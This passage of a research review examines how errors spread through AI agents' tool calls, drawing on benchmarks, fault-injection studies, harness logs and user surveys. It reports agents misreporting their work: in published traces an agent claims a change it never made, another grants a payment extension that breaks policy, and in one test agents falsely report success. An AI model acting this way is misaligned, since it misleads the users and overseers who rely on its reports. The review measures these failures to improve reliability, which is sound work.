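Changes to tool results did the least damage to arguments in this study, but they mostly altered names and formatting and left the values intact. One formatting change, which made the JSON malformed by replacing the last character of the result with an ellipsis, did more harm to the task as a whole. GPT-4o-mini completed 56% of tasks after this change, against about 85% after the other changes to results. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a set of 15,456 test cases with planted faults, found instead that performance fell most when the fault was in a tool's output. The two studies altered tool results in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement. *ToolRobustBench* also found that a high success rate on unaltered tasks did not predict how well a model would cope with faults.

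A false input also does more damage when more agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Teams of agents answered the questions in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the false material was in the agents' shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

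This matches the theory of common-cause errors, since the other agents can outvote one misled agent but not a false premise that they all share. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest accuracy of the three Qwen models on unaltered questions in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was false. The size of the drop also depended on the arrangement. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

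### Hiding the request from later stages

A chain of steps can lose information even when no one plants an error. Many systems divide a task among several model calls and pass a single message from each stage to the next. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance on mathematics problems. In their main pipeline of four stages, the first lists the numbers and the question, the second writes the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. They compared a version in which each later stage received only the previous stage's output with one in which it also received the original problem, which is called re-grounding. The model, stages, instructions and output length limit were the same in both.

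The largest loss was for gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, on 200 competition-style problems from MATH-500. It solved 15.0% when the later stages could not see the problem and 55.5% when they could. The loss was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of a school word-problem set.

Bu and colleagues tested on GSM-Hard whether the extra prompt length from re-grounding helps in itself. They showed the later stages a placebo, the problem with nearly all its words replaced by blanks, which carried at least 60% of the extra tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points on the three models tested. Showing half of the problem also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. These results suggest that the content of the problem matters, but the researchers did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where they found the largest loss. They also did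 not test other uses of the extra tokens, such as a second attempt.

Much of the loss came from the wording of one instruction. If Anna has 12 more apples than Ben and together they have 30, a stage that must list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" may write "12, 30, how many does Ben have?" The next stage cannot recover "more than" and "together" from that note, as the data processing inequality implies. When Bu and colleagues added a request to keep "every relationship stated between them", gemma-3-12B's loss in a three-stage pipeline fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. The added clause reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. Asking for prose instead of a list also helped seven of the nine models on MATH-500.

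The researchers built a pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem in full, the second condensed it and the third solved it. Showing the original problem again helped the solving stage more than the condensing stage, even though the solving stage depends on the condensed version. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to both later stages gained 25.0 points. Showing it only to the solving stage gained 23.5, while showing it only to the condensing stage lost 2.5. The condensing stage already had a good restatement, and its instruction still told it to leave things out.

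Re-grounding the solving stage worked better than re-grounding the condensing stage for all seven models on both sets of problems. On MATH-500, re-grounding only the condensing stage was worse than not re-grounding at all for every model, by 0.5 to 7.0 points. The researchers also predicted from the instructions alone which stages would suffer most, and recorded the predictions before running two new pipelines. The predictions failed, so a developer has to find the weak stage by re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the gain.

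### From mathematics to tool use

Bu and colleagues warn that they do not know whether their advice applies to pipelines that use tools. Their one usable test outside mathematics, on a task called LastLetter, covered two models, and accuracy fell less than on mathematics in all four comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.5 points in one pipeline, against 27.0 on MATH-500. The models they tested are also small, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Among the newer ones, gemma-4-12B still lost 37.0 points, gpt-oss-20B 22.5 and Granite-4.1-8B 10.0.

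The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to tool use, and many agents don't have this problem. For example, the calendar assistant's harness sends the whole conversation back to the model after every call, so the model can reread "next Friday" each time. The experiment is closer to systems in which a planner hands a subtask to another agent, or the harness replaces a long history with a summary, and the same mechanism should apply there. A note such as "pay all invoices due this week" omits the exception for Acme, just as a list of numbers omits "more than", so the agent that makes the payments needs to see the user's message.

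The preference for prose over lists applies less well to tool use. A tool needs exact values in named fields, so the system eventually has to condense the request into a list. Re-grounding can therefore help only up to the step where a model writes the arguments, which is when it would matter most.

Splitting the task into stages may itself be a mistake. A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 55.5% for the re-grounded pipeline, which includes the problem in every stage's input. Across the comparisons in which a single call clearly beat the pipeline without re-grounding, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap.

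A later stage does not always correct an earlier one, even when it can see the request. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) gave multiple-choice questions to a planner, an executor and a critic in turn. The planner proposed an answer, which the executor and then the critic could change after seeing the question and the earlier answers. The planners' errors were their own, not planted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans were wrong for 0.79% of programming questions, while GPT-4o's were wrong for 40.49% of questions from AGIEval, a set taken from standardized exams.

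The best executor, Claude Sonnet 4, had a repair rate of 10.01% and turned right answers into wrong ones in 0.25% of cases. The repair rate looks low because it appears to be a share of all runs on AGIEval, including those in which the plan was right. It corresponds to 79 repairs in 789 runs. If each planner erred equally often in every pipeline it led, about 160 of those runs began with a wrong plan, so Claude repaired roughly half. By the same estimate, GPT-4o as executor repaired fewer than one wrong plan in ten, and about three quarters of the wrong plans it received came from GPT-4o itself. The design cannot show whether it repaired so few because it shared the planner's misconceptions or because it was the weaker model on these questions.

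### Planted errors and natural ones

Barrak's planners show how often models go wrong on their own, which planted errors can't show. The rate was about 50 times higher for one combination of model and subject than for another. But the runs with wrong plans were also those with difficult questions, so comparing them with the rest would mix the effect of the plan with the effect of the difficulty. Gurram's pairs avoid that problem by holding the task fixed, but the model did not make the error itself.

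Natural errors appear harder to repair than planted ones. Before building their benchmark, *CRITICTOOL*, Huang and colleagues ran models on four existing sets of tool tasks and counted how often they recovered from their own mistakes. GPT-4o did so between 17% and 54% of the time, depending on the set. On the planted errors in *CRITICTOOL*, it scored 86 out of 100 for choosing the right tool after the error and 80 for the arguments. The two measures differ, and most of the planted errors were of kinds that tend to produce an error message. Still, we would expect such a gap if models make their own mistakes mainly on tasks they have misunderstood. The planted errors were also partly artificial, since GPT-4o generated many of them. The researchers kept only 18.63% of the generated errors after checking them by hand.

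In Gurram's experiment, the model usually chose the right value and the harness then changed it, so a result for Manchester conflicted with the model's choice. When an assistant misreads "next Friday" as 11 December, the confirmation for 11 December matches its reading. It therefore has less reason to check again than the agents in the experiment had, and even those agents failed more than half of the tasks they would otherwise have got right. However, the harness always changed an argument that was critical to the task, while some natural errors affect arguments that hardly matter.

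Whether an agent could have caught a planted error also depends on what it saw before using the wrong value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs with planted faults in two environments of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent chooses which records to look up, so two runs with the same fault can differ in whether the agent sees evidence against the wrong value. If few or no agents saw such evidence in time, the rate at which they accepted the wrong value doesn't show much about whether agents ignore it. Gurram's 22 points are ambiguous in the same way, because they measure how much damage a wrong argument does, and agents overlooking a visible clue may account for only part of that damage.

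Multiplying the natural error rate by the effect of a planted error gives a rough estimate of the harm in use. In Gurram's cleanly executed runs, the planted error made the models fail 186 of the 277 tasks (67%) that they had otherwise completed correctly. At that rate, if a tool executed a wrong first argument in 5% of requests, about 3.4% of requests would end wrong for this reason. If agents never recovered from their misreadings, the figure would be 5%. Uncertainty about recovery therefore changes the estimate by less than two percentage points, while an error rate of 10% would double it.

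## Benchmarks: which errors models make, and whether they repeat

Planted errors show how much harm a wrong argument does, but not how often a model writes one on its own. Benchmarks measure that by giving models a fixed list of tasks and counting the failures. Some grade each tool call, while others grade the records a run leaves behind. A few also repeat every task to see whether a model that failed once will fail again.

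### From wrong format to wrong meaning

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) grades the call itself. Each test pairs a request and a list of tools with an answer key. The grading code parses the model's call before comparing it with the key, so spacing and argument order don't matter. The function name must match, and the call must include every required argument and none outside the schema. Each value must have the right type and match an accepted value in the key.

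For the calendar assistant, an answer key that accepts only 18 December would fail a call for the 11th, even though the calendar would run it. The grader can catch this error because the key contains the date the user meant, which a harness in daily use does not have. But every request in the test then needs a clear meaning, so the person who writes the key has to remove the ambiguity that misleads assistants in practice.

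Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, argue that tests of this kind leave out what makes real requests hard. In their logs, people bundled several small requests into one message, left details in earlier messages, and switched between tasks, questions and chat. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, reproduces these habits in 256 conversations of four tasks each, and people checked the correct calls by hand. They tested 57 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and none got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations.

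Much of that low figure comes from requiring a model to get all four tasks in a conversation right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model, got 61.0% of individual tasks right, and its success rate fell from 78.1% on the first task in a conversation to 50.4% on the fourth. Multiplying its success rates for the four positions gives 13.0%, close to the 14.45% of conversations it completed.

The errors themselves are more informative. WildToolBench assigns one error to each failed task, so the published percentages convert into numbers of tasks.

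| Error, out of 1,024 tasks | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Grok-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the task | 98 | 19 | 83 |
| Chose the wrong tool | 32 | 123 | 68 |
| Made a redundant call | 92 | 91 | 165 |
| Gave an argument the wrong value | 49 | 62 | 34 |
| Hallucinated an argument | 18 | 33 | 56 |
| Gave an argument the wrong type | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| All failed tasks, including other errors | 399 | 511 | 521 |

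Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in tool use has moved from syntax to meaning. Wrong types, which a schema check would catch, made up no more than 3.5% of errors for any of the 16 models in their breakdown, even those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wrong values made up between 6.5% and 14.8%. The breakdown includes no earlier generation of models, so it shows that errors of meaning now dominate but not when or how much the balance changed.

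It also shows that models with similar scores can fail in different ways. The researchers call Gemini 2.0 Thinking "cautious" and Grok-4 "eager". Gemini refused about five times as many tasks, and Grok-4 chose the wrong tool about four times as often. Refusals are easier for a builder to handle, because a user sees a refusal at once and can rephrase the request, but may never notice a call to the wrong tool.

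### Twenty runs of the same task

An agent can write a correct call and still fail the task, for example by changing the right booking but leaving the support ticket open. A final-state check catches this because it grades the resulting records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark that uses this kind of check on 507 tasks. The tasks come from five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk.

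In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the preference to the booking and close the ticket with the right resolution. Another model plays the guest and gives details only when the agent asks for them. The agent can make its calls in any order. Afterwards, code compares the whole database with the expected one, so an agent that reports adding the preference without doing so fails. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a model also judges one narrow point in the final message, such as whether the agent said the hotel could not guarantee a quiet room.

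Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, starting each run from a fresh copy of the records. If a model completes a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding in a single run (pass@1) is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding in all k runs (pass^k) is p^k. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 65.36% on pass@1, 91.12% on pass@20 and 25.25% on pass^20.

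If GPT-5.4 had the same 65.36% chance of success on every task and its runs were independent, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.02% of tasks (0.6536^20). It passed all 20 on 128 of the 507 tasks. It also failed all 20 on 45 tasks, which would almost never happen under the same assumptions. On the remaining 334 tasks, it passed some runs and failed others. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, but for most tasks it also depends on the run.

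This was already visible in older models. In 2024, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the rate at which a model succeeds in all k runs of a task. Khanal and colleagues cite its result for GPT-4o on retail tasks, which was 61% for one run and 25% for all eight. If each run had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed about 2% of the time.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the Microsoft comparison to 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the table, pass^20 is the share of tasks a model passed in all 20 runs. The last column adds the share of tasks it failed in all 20.

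| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks with the same result in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 347 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% | 173 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 16.17% | 149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 45.56% | 378 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 13.41% | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 7.50% | 92 |

Li and colleagues report a more lenient pass^20 for most models, which is 30.62% for GPT-5.4. If a model passes a task 19 times out of 20, their estimate scores the task as 0.95^20, or about 36%, instead of the zero it gets under the strict count.

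Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on a single run, but Claude Opus 5 has nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every run. GPT-6 Astra ranks below GPT-5.4 on a single run, yet it gave the same result 20 times on three quarters of the tasks, against one third for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra's failures are easier for a builder to find, because one test of a task usually shows how the next run will go. However, retrying helps it less, since it never passed 147 of the tasks.

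A high pass@20 is also hard to turn into a working system, because the builder needs some way to recognize the successful run. The benchmark does this by comparing each run's records with the expected ones, which a hotel doesn't have. Each benchmark run also started from clean records, whereas in use a failed attempt may have refunded the wrong customer before the next one begins.

Some consistent failures may be due as much to the task as to the model, because each task has only one correct end state. In one example, a customer wants an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent finds the ticket and reports its status correctly, and the customer says this solves the problem. The run fails because the agent did not put the ticket on hold, which company policy requires while the carrier investigates. The agent overlooked a rule that a trained employee would be expected to know, but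 it did not misread the customer's words.

The simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini, words its replies differently from run to run, so the 20 runs also test how an agent copes with different phrasing. It may sometimes make things up. Two model judges flagged 6.33% of the 19,390 replies they reviewed as unsupported or contradictory, although two human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of 60 flagged replies. The harness capped each response at 4,096 tokens and used medium reasoning effort where a model allowed it. These settings may put some models at a disadvantage, so the ranking could differ under others.

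The harness does not seem to cause the low scores. Li and colleagues ran HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, in the same sandbox and got results consistent with the published ones for four older models. GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of those problems at least once in five runs and 88.41% in all five, a much smaller gap than on the business tasks. OpenAI's o3-pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.4 in coding but 46 points behind on the business tasks, so short coding tests would lead a builder to expect little difference between them.

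### Failed runs that look finished

Li and colleagues checked 79,853 failed runs from 12 models for signs that would make them seem successful. In 67.24% of them, the agent made at least one call of a kind that changes records, its last tool result contained no explicit error, and it ended with a message that contained no question. A monitor that relied on those signs would accept about two thirds of the failures.

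But Microsoft classed 77.5% of failures as tool errors from which the agent did not effectively recover. The tool returned an error, rejected a call because a condition was not met, or found nothing in a search. It seems odd that most failed runs contain a tool error and most also look clean.

Both can be true because the 67.24% figure concerns only the last tool result, and the error can come earlier. Suppose an agent searches for a guest's booking, finds nothing, and changes a similar one instead. The search failed, but the update succeeded and the agent reports that it has finished. That run belongs to both groups. If the two percentages describe roughly the same runs, at least 45% of failures must be in both.

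The classification also favors tool errors. Its code checks four labels in a fixed order, starting with tool errors, and assigns the first that fits. The last label, for an update that succeeds but leaves the wrong result, is the closest to a wrong-but-valid call, and it applies only to runs that fit none of the other three. Microsoft put 12.1% of failures there. Agents also get many tool errors in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra received an average of 2.1 per run, including successful runs, so the first label has many chances to apply. It covers 97.0% of that model's failures.

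The database comparison suggests that wrong-but-valid calls are much more common than 12.1%. In 43.30% of the failed runs, the agent left a record or change that the task did not call for, so a tool must have accepted the call that produced it. Some field had a wrong value in 77.61% of failures, but this includes old values that the agent should have updated but didn't.

Some agents fail because they do not act on what a tool returns. In one of the published traces, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application has been promoted and wants write access. The agent confirms that the current access is read-only and asks the system to grant write access. The tool returns the error "Employee already has access to this application". The agent needs to remove the old access before granting the new one, but instead it tells the employee that it has made the change.

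Another trace has no tool error. A car insurance customer wants more time to pay. The agent looks up her history and finds two payment extensions in the past 12 months, the maximum for her type of account. It copies that number into a support ticket, grants a third extension and tells her that she now has three. The billing tool accepts the call because its schema doesn't include the extension limit. The agent read the value correctly but failed to apply the rule, so showing it the tool's output again would probably not have helped.

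### Rewording and technical faults

The 20 runs of a Thinkingbox task all begin with the same message from the user. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also varied the request and the tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 of GAIA's tasks, which require browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

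Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools, for example by renaming parameters or writing dates differently. The score for each change is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before it, capped at 1.

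Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or changed format. Paraphrases did more damage, though how much varied widely between models, and the newest models were only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but it fits the experiments with planted errors. In those experiments, models recovered more easily when they were told that a step had failed. A misread request usually gives no such signal, unlike a timeout.

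The experiment does not test this explanation. The researchers also note that they tried only some of the changes agents meet in practice, so agents may have scored well on technical faults partly because those faults were easy. GPT-4o's paraphrases are supposed to keep the meaning of the request, but if one lost a detail, that would lower the agent's score.

Repeating the original request also gave inconsistent results, even with the temperature set to 0 wherever the model allowed it. For a task that succeeds in a share p of its runs, the researchers score consistency as (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, while three successes score 0.04. All scores were low. Agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which matters for auditing, though not for a check of the final state.

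Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. But smaller models may also just fail more consistently, since an agent that always fails also gets a consistency score of 1. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate. On Thinkingbox, for example, MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, so it was extremely consistent while almost never succeeding.

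The researchers use "predictability" to mean calibrated confidence, which is narrower than a builder's ability to foresee what an agent will do. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded, and it should be right on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough to decide which runs to check, however. An agent that rates every run at 70% and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not separate good runs from bad ones. Recent models generally separated them better than earlier models on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

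When agents broke the rules on τ-bench, they most often made a wrong charge or refund, which can satisfy the schema. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two equally accurate models can fail differently, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks each time. A builder can find the fixed set and route those tasks to a person. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are close to such a pair on Thinkingbox. A model that was always right would also be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence, so it would not need the separate measure. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from that point, and the Thinkingbox results make their reply convincing for present models.

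They also consider the objection that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that rigidly follows one sequence of steps may cope badly with an obstacle. They answer that builders can drop or reweight the measures that do not suit their purpose. For tool calls, the objection applies to requiring the same steps every time, but much less to requiring the same result. Two guests who make the same request should get the same change to their bookings, whichever record the agent looks up first.

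### Longer tasks

The Thinkingbox tasks need only about four to nine actions on average. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the standard harness, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

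They argue that this fall is steeper than the a^n formula predicts. For a task four times as long, the formula raises the success rate on a short task to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the formula predicts 28.6% on tasks twice as long, and the actual rate was 12.1%. The researchers explain the gap by suggesting that errors are correlated, because an agent that has made a wrong call or formed a wrong idea tends to persist in it.

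Correlation between errors cannot produce this result alone, because at a fixed error rate per step it leaves more runs free of errors. Failure to recover cannot explain it either, because a^n already assumes that agents never recover. To fall below a^n, an agent must make more errors per step on longer tasks, as the models in Zhao's arithmetic experiments did. The early failures that the researchers report also suggest this. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

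The steeper fall does not appear in all models, either. By the same calculation, six of the ten models did worse than the formula predicts on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, one of them by a fraction of a point. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, only two did worse and eight did better. For example, the formula predicts that Mistral Small 3.2 would succeed on about 30% of these longer tasks, but it succeeded on 62.6%.

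The multiples of two and four are rough, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. With partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

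A builder who relies on short tests can therefore choose the wrong model for long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar success rates on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%. On the longest, Qwen3 30B succeeded 34.3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 54.5%.

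## Systems in use: logs, surveys and incidents

Benchmarks usually run every model in one harness, with simulated tools that execute each call as the harness sends it. On a developer's computer, a call may pass through several programs before it runs, and any of them can change it. Gurram's harness deliberately replaced "London" with "Manchester" after the model had written a correct call, but similar changes happen by accident in ordinary use.

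### Correct calls that change on the way

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied shell calls. In a shell call, the model writes a command for the shell, the program that reads commands on the computer's command line. Coding agents use these calls to run tests, search files and save their work. Each command passes through five layers before it takes effect.

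| Layer | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness packs the model's command into a message |
| Host wrapper | The harness adds some text of its own and hands the command to a shell |
| Shell parse | The shell splits the command into a program name and its arguments |
| Process interface | The operating system starts the program and passes it the arguments |
| Target parser | The program works out what its arguments mean |

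Each layer can have its own rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. Suppose the model issues `console.log("test")`, a line of JavaScript that prints the word "test". If an extra layer treats the quotation marks as marking the start and end of a piece of text, it removes them, and JavaScript gets `console.log(test)`. `test` is now a variable name, so the program stops with an error or, if a variable with that name exists, prints that variable's value.

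Other layers merge pairs of backslashes, which programmers write when they want a single one. In Python, `"C:\\temp"` means a folder called "temp", but `"C:\temp"` contains a tab, because Python reads `\t` as a tab character. The code still runs but looks in the wrong place. Some layers also cut off long commands, drop an empty argument, or split one argument into two.

Running old commands again could delete files or change a database, so Yang and colleagues replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only recorded the text it received. They compared that text with the model's command using the receiving program's own rules, because two commands can look different but mean the same thing.

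Their main data were 47,828 calls that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, made on Windows for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. The researchers picked out the 11,982 calls whose text put them at risk of arriving changed. For Claude Code's Bash tool, these were calls containing code, escape sequences (such as backslash pairs) or long text, and 902 of the 7,491 (12.0%) arrived changed. The rate was 67.0% for commands with a backslash pair and 100% for commands of at least 8,000 characters. It was 6.6% for commands sent through PowerShell, a Windows shell.

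Across both shells, 1,199 calls changed, about 2.5% of all calls in the data. This is a lower bound, because the replay used the shortest text that the harness adds to a command, and some commands broke only with longer text.

Before the researchers installed a repair, 663 calls with merged backslashes had run, and in 535 of them (80.7%) the wrong action ran without any reported error. Commands that the harness cut short were easier to notice, because all 11 that ran before the repair failed with an error. The replay shows that a command changed but not whether the change mattered. For example, losing a backslash from a comment in a program does no harm.

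The rate of altered calls varies with the harness and operating system. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex delivered all 4,012 calls from nine developers unaltered, and Codex delivered a further 161,214 unaltered. Other harnesses did alter calls on Linux. Terminus-2, which types its commands into a terminal as a person would, altered 186 of the 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a tab or a risky exclamation mark. All ten harnesses in the study altered some call on at least one system.

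The calendar assistant would be much less exposed, because `update_event` takes named values and doesn't go through a shell. Structured tools can still alter their input, though. One tool for fetching web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

### Why the model gets the blame

A trace contains the model's call and the result, but not what each layer passed to the next. In the Windows data, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. Yang and colleagues found that 306 of those commands were valid when the model wrote them and that a layer then damaged them. The model made the mistake in 84 cases, and in the other 36 the failure arose in another program that the command had started.

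In all 306 cases, the agent got an error message about text it had written, so it could reasonably conclude that it had written the command badly. It retried and eventually succeeded in 162 cases, retried and gave up in 30, and didn't retry in 114. In a separate test, 13 models each had to save a change to a project with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote correct commands, which a Windows layer then damaged. Only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the agent wrongly reported success.

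People who analyze failures from traces face the same problem. Yang and colleagues had two annotators label a sample of failures and kept 102 on which both agreed. The execution path (the five layers together) had caused 56 of these. The researchers then gave the failures to model judges that read traces.

| Method | Path failures it identified (of 56) | Other failures it wrongly blamed on the path (of 46) |
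|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the whole trace at once | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that reads step by step | 29 | 20 |
| Judge that searches by halving the trace | 25 | 20 |
| Recording what each layer received | 54 | 1 |

The judge that read the whole trace attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the model. That result comes from one method and one older judge model, Qwen2.5-72B. A newer judge might do better, particularly if told that the path can be at fault, but the trace lacks most of the evidence it would need. The path's share of 56 in 102 is not a rate for daily use, because the researchers chose the sample to include each kind of cause. Among the 426 parse errors, the path's share was higher, at 72%.

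Studies that classify agents' failures by reading traces may count some harness faults as model errors, at least when the agents work through a shell.

### Repairing the path

The repair, called INTACT, delivers a command in a form that the faulty layer doesn't interpret. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it writes the command to a file and has the shell run that file, so the wrapper handles only the short instruction to run it. Where no safe form exists, INTACT rejects the call and reports to the agent what did not run. It does this for multi-line commands under `cmd.exe`, the old Windows command prompt, which stops reading at the first line break.

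Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, which triggers a layer to change a call in one version but not the other. In 173 pairs, an agent had passed the harmless version and failed the other after a layer changed a call. When the researchers replayed the agents' recorded actions with the faulty layer repaired, 137 of the 173 (79.2%) passed. They did the same with 187 failures in which no layer had changed a call, and none passed, which is good evidence that the repair corrects only the layer's changes. In most of the 36 pairs that still failed, there was another mistake that no layer had caused, or the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

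The 79.2% is a share of failures in a benchmark that the researchers built from faults they had already seen, so it is weak evidence of how many failures the repair would prevent in everyday work. Over three weeks in production, INTACT rerouted 3,577 Bash commands, 227 of which would otherwise have changed, and added about 4 milliseconds to each.

A fault in one layer can also hide a fault in the next. One way of starting PowerShell led to 69 failures because two layers altered the commands. Fixing only the earlier layer recovered 31 of them, fixing only the later one recovered none, and fixing both recovered all 69. A developer who fixed only the later layer would see no improvement and might conclude that it had not been faulty.

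Agents could do little about this themselves. On the same setup, three models together passed 26 of 201 tasks, and 25 when the instructions explained how the path handles a command. When the harness repaired the path, they passed 127. Without the repair, they passed only 50, even with ten attempts and reflection after each failure.

Yang and colleagues treat the model's call as the intended action, so a call that moves the meeting to the wrong Friday counts as correct if it arrives unchanged. Their changed calls are therefore additional to the misreadings that benchmarks count. With a changed call, the model has interpreted the request correctly and the error enters afterwards, so showing the model the request again cannot help.

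### What builders and users report

Companies seldom share logs like these. Surveys cover more systems, but they rely on what people noticed and chose to report.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or on trial with users. When asked for their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which combines reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance.

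The teams dealt with unreliability mostly by limiting how many steps agents took without human intervention. In 68% of the deployed systems, an agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. This is sensible because, by the compounding formula, if each step has a 95% chance of success, a ten-step run succeeds 60% of the time and a five-step run 77%.

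Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. One agent that handles insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Some teams gave agents read-only access, so only an engineer could carry out the actions they proposed. An agent that misreads a request then can't act on the mistake itself, but the engineer still has to notice that the proposal is wrong.

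Some teams kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the new model broke prompts and tests they had tuned to the old one's behavior. This could happen even when the new model had a better average benchmark score.

Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley, social media and their own contacts, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The researchers asked about systems that had reached users, so teams that abandoned an agent because it was too unreliable are largely missing. Some percentages come from few answers. For example, the finding that 74% rely on people to check outputs comes from 31 respondents. The researchers did not ask what caused the unreliability, so their results cannot separate misread requests from bad data or broken connections.

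Unreliability was also the most common concern among users in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025, and other Claude-based software sorted the answers. Unreliability was raised by 26.7% of users, jobs and the economy by 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy by 21.9%. People could raise several concerns and named 2.3 on average, so unreliability was often not the main one.

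The question behind that ranking was how AI could develop in ways that go against what the person values, so it concerned the future as much as mistakes people had already met. A separate count in the same study reflects experience more directly. About 37% of respondents described AI's unreliability as a harm to good decisions, and about four in five of those had seen it themselves. A researcher in the United States described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways", which is how error propagation looks to a user.

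The respondents already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. An Anthropic product interviewed them and asked about their hopes before their worries. The unreliability category includes false statements, invented citations and the effort of checking, but there is no separate figure for wrong actions by agents. The study is therefore evidence that users care about reliability, but it can't be used to estimate how often tool calls go wrong.

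Neither survey can count silent failures, because users can't report a mistake they never learn about, such as an assistant moving the wrong meeting. Users who do find out rarely know whether the model misread the request or another layer of the system altered the call.

### Incidents and the agents' own explanations

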